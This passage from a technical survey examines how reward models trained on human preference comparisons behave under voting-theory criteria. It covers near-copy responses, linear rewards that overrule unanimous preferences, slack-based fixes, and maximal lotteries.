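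The paper's explanation seems to contain an error. In its example, a rater picks a concise answer over an informative one two times in five, and the paper claims that the ratio condition would raise this to two-thirds if there were three informative answers. The condition would lower it to 2/11. A reward model would predict two-thirds for a pair if it had learned from sets of four in which the rater still chose the concise answer two times in five.

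The experiment used one question and simulated raters, though the researchers report similar results for other questions. The models are old, but the derivation depends on the loss function and on how many versions of each answer the raters see, not on how capable the models are.

Xu and colleagues suggest that splitting larger queries into pairs might be more robust, although it could have other flaws. Whether it helps depends on what the raters report. Suppose they pick only the best of the four answers, and the developer records a win for it over each of the other three. If raters pick the GPT-3.5 answer in 30 of 100 queries, it gets 90 wins. They pick a GPT-4 answer in the other 70, which gives the GPT-3.5 answer 70 losses. The GPT-3.5 answer therefore wins 56% of its 160 comparisons, and the reward model makes the same mistake as before.

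OpenAI's procedure collects full rankings, which avoid this particular reversal. Raters who want an informative answer put the GPT-3.5 answer last, so it loses three comparisons each time instead of one. It then has 90 wins and 210 losses, which matches the raters' 30–70 split.

### Inclusive learning and SLiC

Two other training methods can fail even with ordinary pairs. *Inclusive learning* is meant to make a language model produce different kinds of answer in proportion to how many people prefer them. It uses the logarithm of a response's probability as its reward, so if 60% of raters prefer one response to another, the first should be 1.5 times as likely as the second.

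This works for two responses, but not when one kind of answer has many more wordings. Suppose the kind that 60% of people prefer has 10 possible wordings, and the other kind has N. If each wording of the first kind is one and a half times as likely as each wording of the second, the model produces the first kind with probability

$$\frac{15}{15 + N}$$

This probability is 60% when N is 10, as intended, but 13% when N is 100 and 1.5% when N is 1,000. Xu and colleagues prove that it tends to zero as N grows, even with the usual penalty for drifting from the starting model. They prove the same for *sequence likelihood calibration* (SLiC), which trains a model to make each preferred response more likely than the rejected one by some margin.

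They expect both methods to favour long answers. Suppose 60% of people prefer an idea that takes ten words to express, and 40% prefer one that takes a thousand. The long answer can be worded in far more ways, so the model will usually produce it.

Standard RLHF doesn't have this bias, because tuning multiplies each response's original probability by an amount that depends on its reward. If the starting model gives one kind of answer a total probability of 20%, its total probability after tuning is the same whether that 20% is spread over ten wordings or a thousand, provided they all get the same reward.

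### Robustness to approximate clones

Exact copies are easy to deal with, since a developer can merge them before training. Near-copies are harder. Procaccia and colleagues represent each response as a point in a space, for example by using an *embedding*, a list of numbers that a neural network computes from a text. Similar responses should be close together. Let r be the rewards learned from a set of responses M, and let r′ be the rewards learned after adding a new response x′. A training method is *robust to approximate clones* if, for every set M and every tolerance δ > 0, there is a distance ε > 0 such that whenever x′ lies within ε of some response x in M,

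$$|r'(x) - r'(x')| \le \delta \quad \text{and} \quad |r'(z) - r(z)| \le \delta \ \text{ for every } z \text{ in } M$$

When a near-copy of a response is added, it must get nearly the same reward as the original, and no existing reward may change much. This condition applies when the comparisons reflect the population's true win rates, because in a small sample a near-copy can provide useful extra data.

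This differs from Tideman's clone independence in that it protects all the rewards, not only the winner, and defines copies by their content rather than by their places in the principals' rankings. In the five-principal profile, B and C are clones in Tideman's sense but not copies, since everyone prefers B to C. If C were a copy of B and raters chose between them at random, the fitted rewards would put A 0.41 above both, the same gap as when raters compared only A and B. Copies can change the ranking only when no single set of rewards fits all the win rates.

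Procaccia and colleagues construct a case with three responses, here called X, Y and Z. Forty per cent of raters rank them X > Y > Z, 30% rank them Z > X > Y, and 30% rank them Y > Z > X. Each rater follows the Bradley-Terry model, choosing their top response over their second 91% of the time and over their third 99% of the time. The table gives the share of raters who choose each response over each of the others, and counts a response's comparison with itself as half a win.

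| Response | Against X | Against Y | Against Z | Total | Total with a copy of Z |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 0.50 | 0.64 | 0.45 | 1.59 | 2.04 |
| Y | 0.36 | 0.50 | 0.64 | 1.50 | 2.14 |
| Z | 0.55 | 0.36 | 0.50 | 1.41 | 1.91 |

Without the copy, X has the highest total. Adding a copy of Z gives X another opponent it usually loses to and Y another it usually beats, so Y moves into first place. The fitted rewards follow the Borda ranking, so the reward model also ranks Y above X. Even an exact copy has this effect, so no distance ε is small enough to satisfy the definition.

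If X and Y appear equally often, Y overtakes X once versions of Z make up more than about 42% of the sampled responses. Z's versions make up a third of the responses without the copy and half with it.

### Weighting responses by the space around them

Procaccia and colleagues' remedy is to give each response a weight that depends on how much space it has to itself. The developer fixes a reference space S that contains all possible responses. The weight w(y) is the share of S that is closer to y than to any other response in the data, so the weights add up to 1. In a crowded region, each response is nearest to only a small part of the space and gets a small weight. The new loss is

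$$-\sum_{x,y} w(x)\,w(y)\,P(x \succ y)\,\log \sigma\big(r(x) - r(y)\big) + \frac{\lambda}{2}\sum_x w(x)\,r(x)^2$$

where the second term is a penalty on large rewards.

In their illustration, the space is a square with responses at three corners. The bottom-left and top-right responses each get 37.5% of the weight, and the bottom-right one gets 25%. Someone then adds a near-copy of the top-right response, a tenth of the way along the top edge. The bottom-left response now gets 34% and the bottom-right one 24%. The top-right response and its copy share the remaining 42%, only slightly more than the original had alone. If all responses counted equally, the copy would have raised that corner's share from a third to a half.

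The weighted fit satisfies the same win-rate equation as the standard fit with a penalty, except that the weights replace the sampling frequencies. The method therefore still ranks responses by average win rate, as the Borda rule does, but against alternatives spread evenly over the response space. In effect, it ranks responses as if raters had compared every possible response and treated each unseen one like its nearest neighbour in the data.

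So the method removes the effect of copies but not the effect of other options. In the five-principal profile, it still ranks B above A whenever C has more than a fifth of the space. This could easily happen if C is far from both A and B, even though C can never win.

Procaccia and colleagues prove that the weighted method is robust to approximate clones if each rater's rewards change gradually across the space, meaning that, for some constant K, a rater's rewards for any two responses differ by at most K times the distance between the responses. The proof also assumes that raters have compared every pair often enough to reveal the true win rates, and that each response's reward can be set independently.

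The required distance ε between the copy and the original is proportional to δ², where δ is the permitted change in rewards, so halving δ means the copy must be four times as close. The constant of proportionality depends on the existing responses, so the bound doesn't give one distance that works for every dataset. The bound is weaker when a response has very little space around it.

### The Paris case study

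The researchers tried the method on a single request, "Describe Paris". OpenAI's gpt-4o-mini wrote short descriptions focusing on romance, art or food, and also played three types of rater:

| Share of raters | Really like | Mildly interested in | Very uninterested in |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | Romance | Art | Food |
| 30% | Food | Romance | Art |
| 30% | Art | Food | Romance |

These preferences follow the same pattern as those for X, Y and Z. The original dataset has 1,000 comparisons, each between two topics drawn at random. The second dataset, also with 1,000 comparisons, adds "restaurants" as a fourth topic. Half of the descriptions are then about food or restaurants, so the 42% threshold correctly predicts that art overtakes romance.

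Procaccia and colleagues trained small neural networks on embeddings of the descriptions and averaged the results over 20 runs. With the standard loss, romance had the highest average reward in the original dataset and art had the highest in the second. With the weighted loss, each of the three average rewards was about the same in both datasets, and romance had the highest in both.

The differences between topics were small. The paper plots the rewards on a scale from about −0.04 to 0.04, and even for a gap of 0.08, the reward model predicts that only 52% of raters would prefer the higher-scoring response. Strong tuning could still magnify such a gap.

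The case study goes beyond the theorem by using each description in only one comparison, which is closer to real training data. Encouragingly, the method still worked. But the researchers deliberately created the imbalance, and they acknowledge that the result doesn't show how often near-copies cause trouble in practice. A plain request to describe Paris might produce more balanced answers.

### How the weights depend on the space

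The developer has to choose the embedding, the distance measure and the reference space, and each choice can affect the ranking. Suppose X, Y and Z lie on a line at 0.2, 0.4 and 0.8. If the reference space runs from 0 to 1, X and Y each get 30% of the weight and Z gets 40%, so X comes first. If it runs from 0 to 1.2, Z gets 50% and Y comes first, even though nobody has added a copy or changed their preferences.

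It is hard to say where the space of possible responses should end. In the case study, Procaccia and colleagues used a unit cube and estimated the weights by drawing 100,000 random points from it. They acknowledged that the cube may include many points that don't correspond to reasonable answers, so they also tried a smaller space, in which every coordinate was within a factor of two of the same coordinate in some observed response. The results were similar.

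The cube had about 1,500 dimensions, so a random point in it was typically more than ten units from the centre of the responses, whereas OpenAI's embeddings have length 1. Unless the researchers rescaled the data, nearly all of the cube was far from every response. The weights may then have depended more on which responses stuck out in a particular direction than on how many other responses were nearby.

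The guarantee also depends on the embedding. Two answers might use almost the same words but give opposite advice. If the embedding places them close together, they share a weight as if they were copies, even though raters may strongly prefer one. The constant K must then be very large, and the guarantee covers only copies that are extremely close. Halpern and colleagues conclude that the method shifts the developer's task from finding duplicates to specifying when two responses count as close.

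Still, weighting by space has a clear advantage over weighting by frequency, because the developer can fix the space before seeing the data, and adding fifty paraphrases of a favourite answer doesn't enlarge it. This helps with both causes of unbalanced data that Procaccia and colleagues mention, deliberate manipulation and accidental repetition.

### Other ways to handle copies

In the square example, the top-right response and its near-copy share 42% of the weight, but the original gets only 2.5% and the copy gets 39.5%, because the copy lies between the original and most of the space. Berriaud and Wattenhofer (2025), in *Clone-Robust Weights in Metric Spaces*, criticise the method for this uneven split and show that the weights jump when a copy becomes exact. An exact copy would share the corner's weight equally with the original, but moving it slightly to the left would give it nearly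 all of that weight.

With complete data, the way weight is divided among near-copies hardly affects the rewards. Raters treat the copies almost identically, so only their total weight matters. With few comparisons, the division could matter a good deal, because the reward model would learn mainly from whichever version had the larger weight. Someone able to add responses and false comparisons might use copies of a genuine response to leave its real comparisons with almost no influence.

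Berriaud and Wattenhofer also show why this is difficult to fix. We might want copies to share the weight of a single response, and responses in symmetrical positions to get equal weights. Suppose three responses are close together and a fourth is far away. If the three are equally far from each other, each should get a sixth of the total weight. If two of them are much closer to each other than to the third, those two should count as copies of one response, so they get an eighth each and the third gets a quarter. This holds even when all three are almost identical, so the two requirements sometimes force near-copies to have very different weights.

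They solve this by relaxing the first requirement. Near-copies must get nearly equal weights, and adding a copy may noticeably change only the weights of responses within a chosen distance of it. They prove that such weights exist in Euclidean space and give ways to approximate them by random sampling. They designed the weights mainly for benchmarks that combine many tasks, where several similar tasks would otherwise count too much. A developer could use the same weights in a reward model's loss, but would still have to choose a distance measure.

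Procaccia and colleagues suggest grouping similar responses before training and treating each group as one option, which would also give each option more comparisons. However, two groups could still be near-copies of each other, and the result would depend on how the developer divided the responses. Changing the aggregation rule wouldn't fully solve the problem either. Halpern and colleagues note that maximal lotteries are unaffected by exact copies but can change when someone adds a near-copy, however close.

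Another approach is to learn from people's choices which responses are copies. Suppose raters compare "dog", "cat" and "feline" in pairs, and every pair splits evenly. Three unrelated, equally popular pets would give the same result. But if raters choose the best of all three, "dog" gets half the choices, whereas each unrelated pet would get a third. Detecting that "cat" and "feline" compete for the same supporters therefore requires the larger set.

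Halpern and colleagues describe a more general model by Cherapanamjeri and colleagues (2026), in which a person's rewards for different responses can be correlated, so somebody who likes one version of an answer tends to like the others. Under certain structural conditions, people's choices of the best of three responses are essentially enough to identify the model, but pairwise choices are not. The failures that Xu and colleagues found with larger sets therefore come from fitting a logit model to the choices, which discards the evidence about which responses are copies.

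## Learned rewards that overrule unanimous and majority preferences

If every principal prefers A to B, the Borda and Copeland rules rank A higher, and so does a Bradley-Terry fit that can give each response any score. A real reward model, which computes all its scores from the same parameters, can still score B above A. Arrow's theorem doesn't predict this failure, because it concerns rules that may return any ranking, whereas a reward model can return only the rankings that its parameters can produce.

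### One weight vector for every response

The simplest model of this kind describes each response y by a list of d numbers, its *feature vector* x_y, and gives each feature a weight:

$$r(y) = \theta \cdot x_y = \theta_1 x_{y,1} + \dots + \theta_d x_{y,d}$$

Halpern and colleagues relate this to one way of building reward models, in which developers remove the last layer of a trained language model, use the remaining layers to compute features, and fit only the weights on those features. Luise Ge and colleagues call the setting *linear social choice* in *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback*. They assume that each principal has a weight vector and ranks responses by the scores that vector gives. The developer sees the rankings but not the principals' weights, and has to choose one weight vector for everybody.

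This rules out many rankings. With a single feature, for example, only two opposite rankings are possible.

Training chooses the weights that minimise a total loss, with one term for each principal i and each pair in which i prefers y to z:

$$\sum_i \sum_{y \succ_i z} \ell\big(r(z) - r(y)\big)$$

Ge and colleagues prove that the best-fitting reward can violate both unanimity and majority consistency for any convex loss ℓ that meets two conditions. Some difference in scores must give a lower loss than a tie, and ℓ must be either nondecreasing or strictly convex. The Bradley-Terry loss, ℓ(t) = log(1 + e^t), and the other losses in common use meet both conditions.

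The theorem assumes a complete ranking from every principal, so its result doesn't depend on missing data. Each requirement can also be met. Some weight vector always satisfies all the unanimous preferences, because each principal's own vector does, and majority consistency applies only when some weight vector can produce the majority's ranking.

### A short comparison with one principal

The failure is easiest to understand in an example with only one principal, from *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules* (Hollender and Kraiczy, 2026). The principal's weights are (ε, 1), with ε between 0 and 1. Response X is at (1, 0), Y is at (0, 0) and Z is at (−δ, δ), where δ is small. The principal scores X at ε, Z at δ(1 − ε) and Y at 0, so the ranking is X, Z, Y.

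If the fitted weight vector must have length 1, then with ε = 0.5 and δ = 0.1 the best Bradley-Terry fit is about (0.998, 0.055). This fit scores Z at −0.09 and Y at 0, so it ranks Y above Z even though the only principal prefers Z.

| Comparison | Distance between the responses | Loss at the best fit | Loss with the principal's own weights, scaled to length 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| X over Y | 1.00 | 0.31 | 0.49 |
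| X over Z | 1.10 | 0.29 | 0.51 |
| Z over Y | 0.14 | 0.74 | 0.67 |

Using the principal's own weights would reduce the loss on the third comparison, between Y and Z, by 0.07 but raise the loss on the other two by 0.40. Y and Z are so close together that no weight vector of length 1 can separate their scores by much. Their comparison therefore adds roughly log 2, or 0.69, to the loss whatever the weights are. The fit depends mostly on the other two comparisons, where the options are farther apart, and putting nearly all the weight on the first feature keeps the loss on both low.

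Without the limit on length, the problem would disappear. Multiplying the principal's weights by 100 gives scores of 50 for X, 5 for Z and 0 for Y, and the total loss falls below 0.01. Hollender and Kraiczy describe the limit as a budget, which minimising the loss uses first on common directions and long comparisons. Developers often impose a similar limit when they penalise large rewards.

### Disagreement in place of a length limit

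With several principals, the weights can stay small even without an explicit limit. If two-thirds of the votes favour one response over another, the loss on that comparison is lowest when the favoured response's reward is higher by log 2, and a larger gap increases the loss. When disputed comparisons point in enough different directions, they restrict the whole weight vector.

Hollender and Kraiczy treat written principles, like those in Constitutional AI, as the voters, and think the linear model suits principles better than it suits people. Two or three principles will often all agree, while a large group of raters seldom does. A single concept such as helpfulness also more plausibly corresponds to one direction in an embedding than a person's whole taste does.

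Suppose helpfulness has two votes and harmlessness has one, and each principle ranks four responses by its own feature:

| Response | Helpfulness | Harmlessness | Fitted reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 8 | 0 |
| 2 | 2.01 | 8.01 | −0.01 |
| 3 | 3 | 6 | 0.48 |
| 4 | 6 | 2 | 0.87 |

The table sets the reward of response 1 to zero. The two principles rank every pair differently except responses 1 and 2, where both rank response 2 higher. Yet the best Bradley-Terry fit gives negative weights to both helpfulness (−0.57) and harmlessness (−0.52), so it ranks response 2 last.

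The more helpful response wins by two votes to one in both comparisons, so the reward should rise from response 1 to response 3 and again from 3 to 4, and the loss favours reward steps of similar size. But helpfulness rises by 1 in the first step and by 3 in the second, while harmlessness falls by 2 and then by 4. The only weights that produce reward steps of 0.48 and 0.39 are negative for both helpfulness and harmlessness.

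A gap of 0.01 between two almost identical responses would hardly matter, but the model uses the same weights to score responses that nobody has compared. A response with 3 for helpfulness and 9 for harmlessness is one point better than response 1 on both principles, yet its reward is 1.1 lower. The model would predict that response 1 gets three-quarters of the votes, when it would get none.

A larger score difference in the unanimous comparison would have prevented this. If response 2 had been half a point better than response 1 on both principles, the best fit would have given both features positive weights.

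The proof by Ge and colleagues also relies on responses that lie close together. They take three responses that two groups of principals rank in opposite orders, and add a near-copy of each. Both groups prefer one of the copies to its original, but the fitted reward reverses that preference. In the published version, the weights they give the larger group don't produce the ranking they claim. Nasipuri, Chowdhury and Roy (2026), in *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment*, mention an error of this kind and say that it can be corrected. Giving that group a large enough second weight corrects the error.

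### More flexible reward models

The problem comes from restricting the scores, so a more flexible model helps with any particular set of responses. But Hollender and Kraiczy prove that for polynomial reward functions of any fixed degree k, there is another set of responses for which the best fit violates both unanimity and majority consistency. Their construction needs only two features and three votes, divided two to one as in the example above.

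The construction uses k(k + 1) + 2 responses for a polynomial reward of degree k, which is 4 for a linear reward and 112 for degree 10. Two of the responses are almost in the same place, and under both principles the same one should rank higher. The rest lie on k lines, with k + 1 on each line. They are enough to determine the whole polynomial, including its slope near the close pair, and they are placed so that it slopes the wrong way there. The close pair are too near each other for the unanimous comparison between them to change the slope much.

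Hollender and Kraiczy prove a similar result for neural networks with one hidden layer, whose units pass on positive inputs and output zero otherwise. For every width of two or more units, they find a limit on the size of the parameters under which the best network can violate unanimity. Their construction compares every pair of responses and needs 27 responses for two hidden units and about 1.5 million for a hundred. Smaller examples may exist, but the proof gives no reason to expect the failure in a wide network trained on a modest dataset. They conjecture that deeper networks and transformers of any fixed size can fail too.

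### Evenly spread comparisons

The developer can also change the data. A linear reward compares two options using only the difference between their feature vectors, which has a direction and a length. Hollender and Kraiczy show that if these differences cover all directions evenly and have the same length, the best linear fit respects unanimity. The result requires a convex loss that meets a few mild conditions, and at least two principals whose weight vectors point in different directions.

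The proof uses the fact that, with even coverage, the loss from each principal depends only on the length of the fitted weight vector and its angle to that principal's own vector. For a given length, a smaller angle means a lower loss. Suppose the fit gives a lower score to some change that every principal likes. Turning the fitted vector towards that change, without changing its length, reduces its angle to every principal's vector. Every principal's loss falls, so the original weights weren't the best fit.

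This guarantee covers responses that nobody has compared. If all the principals like at least one change, a weight vector respects every possible unanimous preference if and only if it is a sum of the principals' own vectors with multipliers that are nonnegative and not all zero. Harsanyi's theorem gives a group's utility the same form. In the example, neither helpfulness nor harmlessness may have a negative weight.

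Covering all directions evenly isn't enough if the lengths differ. Hollender and Kraiczy give a two-feature case where the directions are uniform and the lengths follow an ellipse, yet the Bradley-Terry fit still reverses a unanimous preference. The developer can easily equalise the lengths by dividing each difference by its length before computing the loss. In the helpfulness example, that alone makes both weights positive.

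However, equal lengths give a comparison between two paraphrases as much influence as one between two completely different answers. If raters choose between paraphrases more or less at random, this adds noise to the fit. Spreading the directions evenly is harder still, and may require reweighting the data or collecting more. Whether the directions are evenly spread also depends on the embedding, as do Procaccia and colleagues' weights for near-copies.

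Majority consistency can fail even with ideal data, but Hollender and Kraiczy doubt that it is desirable here. If the votes are split between two principles, majority consistency makes the reward follow the first principle alone when it has 51% of the votes and the second alone when the first has 49%. A developer who wants to balance helpfulness against harmlessness would probably prefer the weights on the two principles to change gradually.

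### A Copeland rule for linear rewards

Training on majority labels makes an unrestricted reward model follow the Copeland rule. Ge and colleagues show that a linear reward fitted to majority labels satisfies majority consistency but can still violate unanimity. Every rule that uses only the direction of each majority can violate unanimity when it has to return a linear ranking.

The proof uses a case in which the majority preferences form a ranking that no weight vector can produce, so any linear ranking must reverse at least one of them. A rule that uses only majorities treats a vote of 3 to 2 the same as a vote of 5 to 0. Whichever pair it reverses, some set of principals with the same majorities is unanimous about that pair, and the rule overrules them too.

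Their solution, *leximax Copeland subject to Pareto optimality*, therefore handles unanimous preferences separately. It fills the ranking from the top, each time taking the remaining response with the most majority wins and checking whether some weight vector could put it in that place while keeping the places already filled and respecting every unanimous preference. If not, it tries the response with the next most wins. Each check is a small linear program, and ranking m responses takes on the order of m² checks.

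The resulting rule satisfies unanimity and majority consistency. It also puts first any response that most principals rank first, and moving the winner up in a principal's ranking can't make it lose. The developer needs to know only which response the majority prefers in each pair and which pairs are unanimous, not the complete rankings. A sample of raters can approximate both.

All this depends on every principal's ranking coming from some weight vector. If even one principal cares about something the features don't capture, there may be no linear ranking that respects all the unanimous preferences, in which case the method can't fill even the first place in its ranking.

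In the helpfulness example the assumption holds, and the rule ranks the responses 4, 3, 2, 1, as helpfulness does. Many weight vectors produce this ranking, and the rule doesn't specify which to use. One such vector gives helpfulness a weight of 1 and harmlessness a weight of −0.5. With those weights, a new response that beat response 1 by 0.1 on helpfulness and 1 point on harmlessness would score lower than response 1. So the guarantee covers only the responses that were ranked. The weights also set the gaps between scores, which determine how strongly tuning favours one response over another.

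Other voting rules don't adapt to linear rewards any more easily. The Kemeny rule chooses the ranking that agrees with the most pairwise opinions, and it ordinarily respects unanimity. Ge and colleagues find that it can overrule a unanimous preference when it must choose among the rankings a linear reward can produce.

### Adding slack to each response

Nasipuri and colleagues drop the assumption about principals and let each response deviate from the linear score:

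$$r(y) = \theta \cdot x_y + \varepsilon_y$$

The *slack* ε_y is a correction specific to response y. A linear program finds the weights and slacks that minimize Σ|ε_y| while keeping the preferred response's score at least η higher in every unanimous or majority pair. Each weight must lie between −1 and 1, because otherwise the program could reduce the slack by making the weights very large.

If the majority preferences form cycles, the program has to ignore some of them. It orders the responses by their number of majority defeats, fewest first, and drops each majority preference that contradicts this order. It never drops a unanimous preference, because if everybody prefers A to B, then B loses to A and to every response that beats A, so A has fewer defeats.

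The program always has a solution, because slack alone can produce any ranking. With four responses and all the weights at zero, slacks of 1.5η, 0.5η, −0.5η and −1.5η are enough, for a total of 4η. The same spacing works for m responses, so the total never has to exceed η⌊m²/4⌋. In the worst case, it must be at least half of that. Nasipuri and colleagues point out that the total stays bounded as m grows if η is no more than about 1/m². The benefit is limited, though, because a smaller η also means that the preferred response leads by less.

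A bigger difficulty is that slack is defined only for responses in the data. A new response has none, so the finished reward model must use the weights alone, which no longer come with any guarantee. The weights that need the least slack can be a bad choice. In one of the paper's examples, four responses lie at −3, −2, −1 and 60 on a single feature, and one principal ranks them −1, −2, 60, −3 from best to worst. The program gives a slightly negative weight, which reverses four of the six pairs. A positive weight would reverse only two, but it needs more slack.

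A second version of the program therefore adds a penalty equal to λ times the total amount by which the weights alone fall short of the required leads. In the example, a λ of 30 makes the weight positive and raises the total slack from 3.03 to 4.95. However large λ is, the total slack can't exceed (η + Δ√d)⌊m²/4⌋, where Δ is the greatest distance between the two responses in any constrained pair.

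Nasipuri and colleagues tested both versions on data from an experiment in democratic deliberation, in which people in groups of five each ranked four statements written by a language model. They combined 500 of these elections and used a sentence embedding with 768 features. The table shows the share of preferences that each method's weights reversed, without any slack.

| Method | All pairs | Unanimous pairs | Other majority pairs |
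|---|---|---|---|
| Bradley-Terry | 17.51% | 2.24% | 22.71% |
| Least slack | 1.59% | 0.65% | 1.91% |
| Slack with penalty | 1.39% | 0.44% | 1.72% |

The paper reports a 16.12% improvement, which is the drop in percentage points from 17.51% to 1.39%. The second version therefore removed about 92% of the violations.

The comparison favours the linear programs because it counts violations of the same preferences they were built to satisfy. Bradley-Terry training gives a 3 to 2 majority less weight than a unanimous vote, and can reasonably reverse the closer vote when the two conflict. A fairer test would use elections that none of the methods had seen. The result for unanimous pairs is more informative, because any reversal of a unanimous preference is hard to defend. A linear Bradley-Terry fit can overrule all five people on real preferences, though it did so for only about one unanimous pair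 in 45.

### Large trained reward models

Most large reward models have more freedom than the linear theory allows. Halpern and colleagues call the linear model a convenient special case and note that developers often train the features along with the final weights. Nasipuri and colleagues show that a linear model with d features can produce any ranking of up to d + 1 responses, provided their feature vectors have no special alignment. With 768 features, that covers up to 769 responses. Within that limit, a linear model can match any set of scores, so its best fit is the same as an unrestricted model's and respects unanimity.

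Developers rarely compare that many responses to one prompt, but they use the same parameters for all prompts. A large dataset easily contains more responses than the model has features, and comparisons on one topic can then distort the scores on another.

The constructed examples also need a coincidence in which everyone prefers the same one of two responses that the features barely distinguish. This could happen naturally when two answers share nearly all their words but one gets a crucial fact wrong. Training the features on the raters' comparisons should separate such pairs, provided the data contain enough of them.

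None of the three papers tests a large reward model with trained features. Ge and colleagues say that their results are theoretical and that they weren't trying to outperform existing methods. Ordinary training data has only one judgement per pair, so nobody can tell from it which preferences are unanimous. If each pair is labelled separately under each principle, a developer can pick out the pairs on which all the principles agree and count how many the reward model reverses.

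A simpler way to protect unanimity is to use the same labels to fit a separate reward for each principle, then add the rewards with positive weights. If every reward scores A above B, so does the sum. Each reward must still rank A and B correctly, and the example with one principal shows that a limit on a reward's own weights can make it misrank two close responses.

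## Randomised choice from pairwise preferences

When majority preferences form a cycle, any scoring of the options contradicts at least one majority or gives two options the same score. Another approach uses the pairwise preferences directly and draws the response from a lottery that no other lottery beats on average. Kreweras proposed these *maximal lotteries* in 1965, and Peter Fishburn studied them in detail in 1984. Nash learning from human feedback, a newer method, trains language models toward a maximal lottery.

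### A game played with majority margins

The *majority margin* of x over y is the share of principals who prefer x to y minus the share who prefer y to x. Suppose 20 principals rank actions A, B and C from best to worst. Nine rank them B, C, A; four rank them A, B, C; four rank them A, C, B; and three rank them C, A, B. A beats B by 11 to 9, a margin of 0.1. B beats C by 13 to 7, a margin of 0.3, and C beats A by 12 to 8, a margin of 0.2.

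In a two-player game, each player secretly names an action, and the loser pays the winner the margin between the two actions. The table shows what the first player receives.

| First player names | Second names A | Second names B | Second names C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0.1 | −0.2 |
| B | −0.1 | 0 | 0.3 |
| C | 0.2 | −0.3 | 0 |

A player who always names the same action will lose to an opponent who knows it. But a player who names A with probability 1/2, B with probability 1/3 and C with probability 1/6 breaks even on average whatever the opponent does. Against A, for example, this player loses 0.1 a third of the time and wins 0.2 a sixth of the time. These probabilities are the maximal lottery. In general, a lottery p is maximal if

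$$\sum_{x,y} p(x)\,q(y)\,M(x,y) \ge 0 \quad \text{for every lottery } q$$

where M(x, y) is the margin of x over y. John von Neumann's minimax theorem guarantees that at least one such lottery exists, and a linear program can find it. According to Brandl, Brandt and Seedig (2015), in *Consistent Probabilistic Social Choice*, there is almost always only one.

In a three-way cycle, each action's probability is proportional to the margin between the other two. A therefore gets the highest probability here, although B has more first places and a better Borda total. Only C beats A, and C is risky to choose because B beats it by the largest margin. When there is a Condorcet winner, the lottery picks it for certain, as it does with A in the five-principal profile.

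The margins also don't depend on how often the developer samples each pair, provided there are enough comparisons to estimate them. In the five-principal profile, raising C's share of the sampled responses from 15% to 25% reverses a standard reward model's ranking of A and B but doesn't affect the maximal lottery.

### Removing options and adding copies

Removing an option that has zero probability leaves the lottery maximal, because the lottery already did at least as well as every rival and now has fewer rivals. Brandl and Brandt (2017), in *Arrovian Aggregation of Convex Preferences*, illustrate this with 100 delegates considering four proposals for a national budget. The maximal lottery gives A and B one-sixth each, C two-thirds and D nothing, although D beats B by 55 to 45. The delegates could treat these probabilities as proportions and adopt a budget that mixes the first three proposals.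 If somebody withdraws D, the same mixture is still the best.

Removing an option that has a positive probability can change the odds among the remaining options. In the 20-principal example, B has a one-third chance only because C beats A. If C drops out, A beats B by 11 to 9 and gets all the probability. This doesn't violate option-set consistency, which applies here to whole lotteries, because the old lottery included C and is no longer available. But it does violate Luce's ratio condition, because the odds of A against B were 3:2 and A is now certain.

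Maximal lotteries also satisfy clone independence. If somebody replaces A with several versions that every principal ranks next to each other, B and C keep their probabilities, and the versions of A together get A's half. A near-copy, unlike an exact copy, can change the lottery a great deal.

Suppose 101 of 200 principals prefer A to B, so the maximal lottery picks A for certain. Somebody then adds A′, a slightly reworded A. Two principals rank A first, B second and A′ third. Of the rest, 99 put both versions above B and 99 put both below it. If 150 of the 200 prefer the new wording, A beats B by 101 to 99, B beats A′ by 101 to 99, and A′ beats A by 150 to 50. The maximal lottery now gives B a 96% chance of winning, and A and A′ 2% each. If the two principals had also put both versions above B, A′ would have won for certain. The weights that Procaccia and colleagues use to limit the effect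 of near-copies don't carry over directly, because they change how much each comparison counts in a reward model's loss, not the majority margins that the lottery uses.

### The case from consistency between groups

Brandl, Brandt and Seedig derive maximal lotteries from two requirements. *Population-consistency* requires that a lottery chosen by each of two separate groups also be among the choices of the combined group. *Composition-consistency* strengthens clone independence by also requiring that the clones' combined probability be divided among them in proportion to the probabilities they would get if they were the only options.

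Maximal lotteries are population-consistent because the combined group's margins are a weighted average of the two groups' margins, so a lottery that never loses on average in either group can't lose on average in the combined one. It is harder to prove that no other rule meets both requirements. That proof assumes that the rule is continuous, follows a single voter's preference between two options, returns just one lottery for nearly every profile, and accepts any mixture of two lotteries that it accepts.

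The two requirements conflict without lotteries. Points systems such as the Borda rule are population-consistent but mishandle clones. Some rules that always elect a Condorcet winner handle clones well, but they can't be population-consistent. Brandl and colleagues therefore present maximal lotteries as one way to settle the dispute between Borda and Condorcet. Random dictatorship is population-consistent and meets the weaker clone condition, but it lets only the people who rank a group of clones first decide how to divide the group's share of the probability.

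The original proof describes a profile by the fraction of voters who hold each ranking. *Consistent Probabilistic Social Choice Revisited* (Brandl and Brandt, 2026) transfers the result to the usual setting with a finite number of voters.

### Arrow's conditions for lotteries

*Arrovian Aggregation* derives the same rule from Arrow's conditions. Brandl and Brandt let the principals and the group compare lotteries as well as single options. They require these comparisons to be continuous and convex, but not transitive. Convexity implies, for example, that someone who prefers each of two lotteries to a third also prefers any mixture of the two to the third. These conditions ensure that, among all lotteries over the available options, at least one is best, meaning that no other is preferred to it.

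Brandl and Brandt show that, when principals may rank the single options in any order, Arrow's conditions and equal treatment of principals are compatible only if each principal prefers whichever of two lotteries is more likely to yield the option they rank higher. With preferences of this kind, only one rule treats everyone equally and satisfies unanimity and independence. It places lottery p above lottery q when a randomly chosen principal is more likely to prefer a draw from p to a draw from q than the reverse. The best lotteries under this rule are the maximal lotteries.

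The restriction on preferences is severe. Most people who value A at 10, B at 9 and C at 0 would rather have B for certain than a gamble with a two-thirds chance of A and a one-third chance of C. Under the theory, a principal with these values prefers the gamble, because it gives something better than B two times out of three.

It also lets an individual's preferences form a cycle. Suppose somebody ranks four options A, B, C, D and compares three lotteries:

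- B for certain
- A with probability 40% and C with probability 60%
- A with probability 55% and D with probability 45%

Getting B for certain beats the 40–60 lottery, since B is better than C. The 40–60 lottery beats the 55–45 lottery by 45% to 33%, and they tie when both produce A. But the 55–45 lottery beats getting B for certain, so the three comparisons form a cycle.

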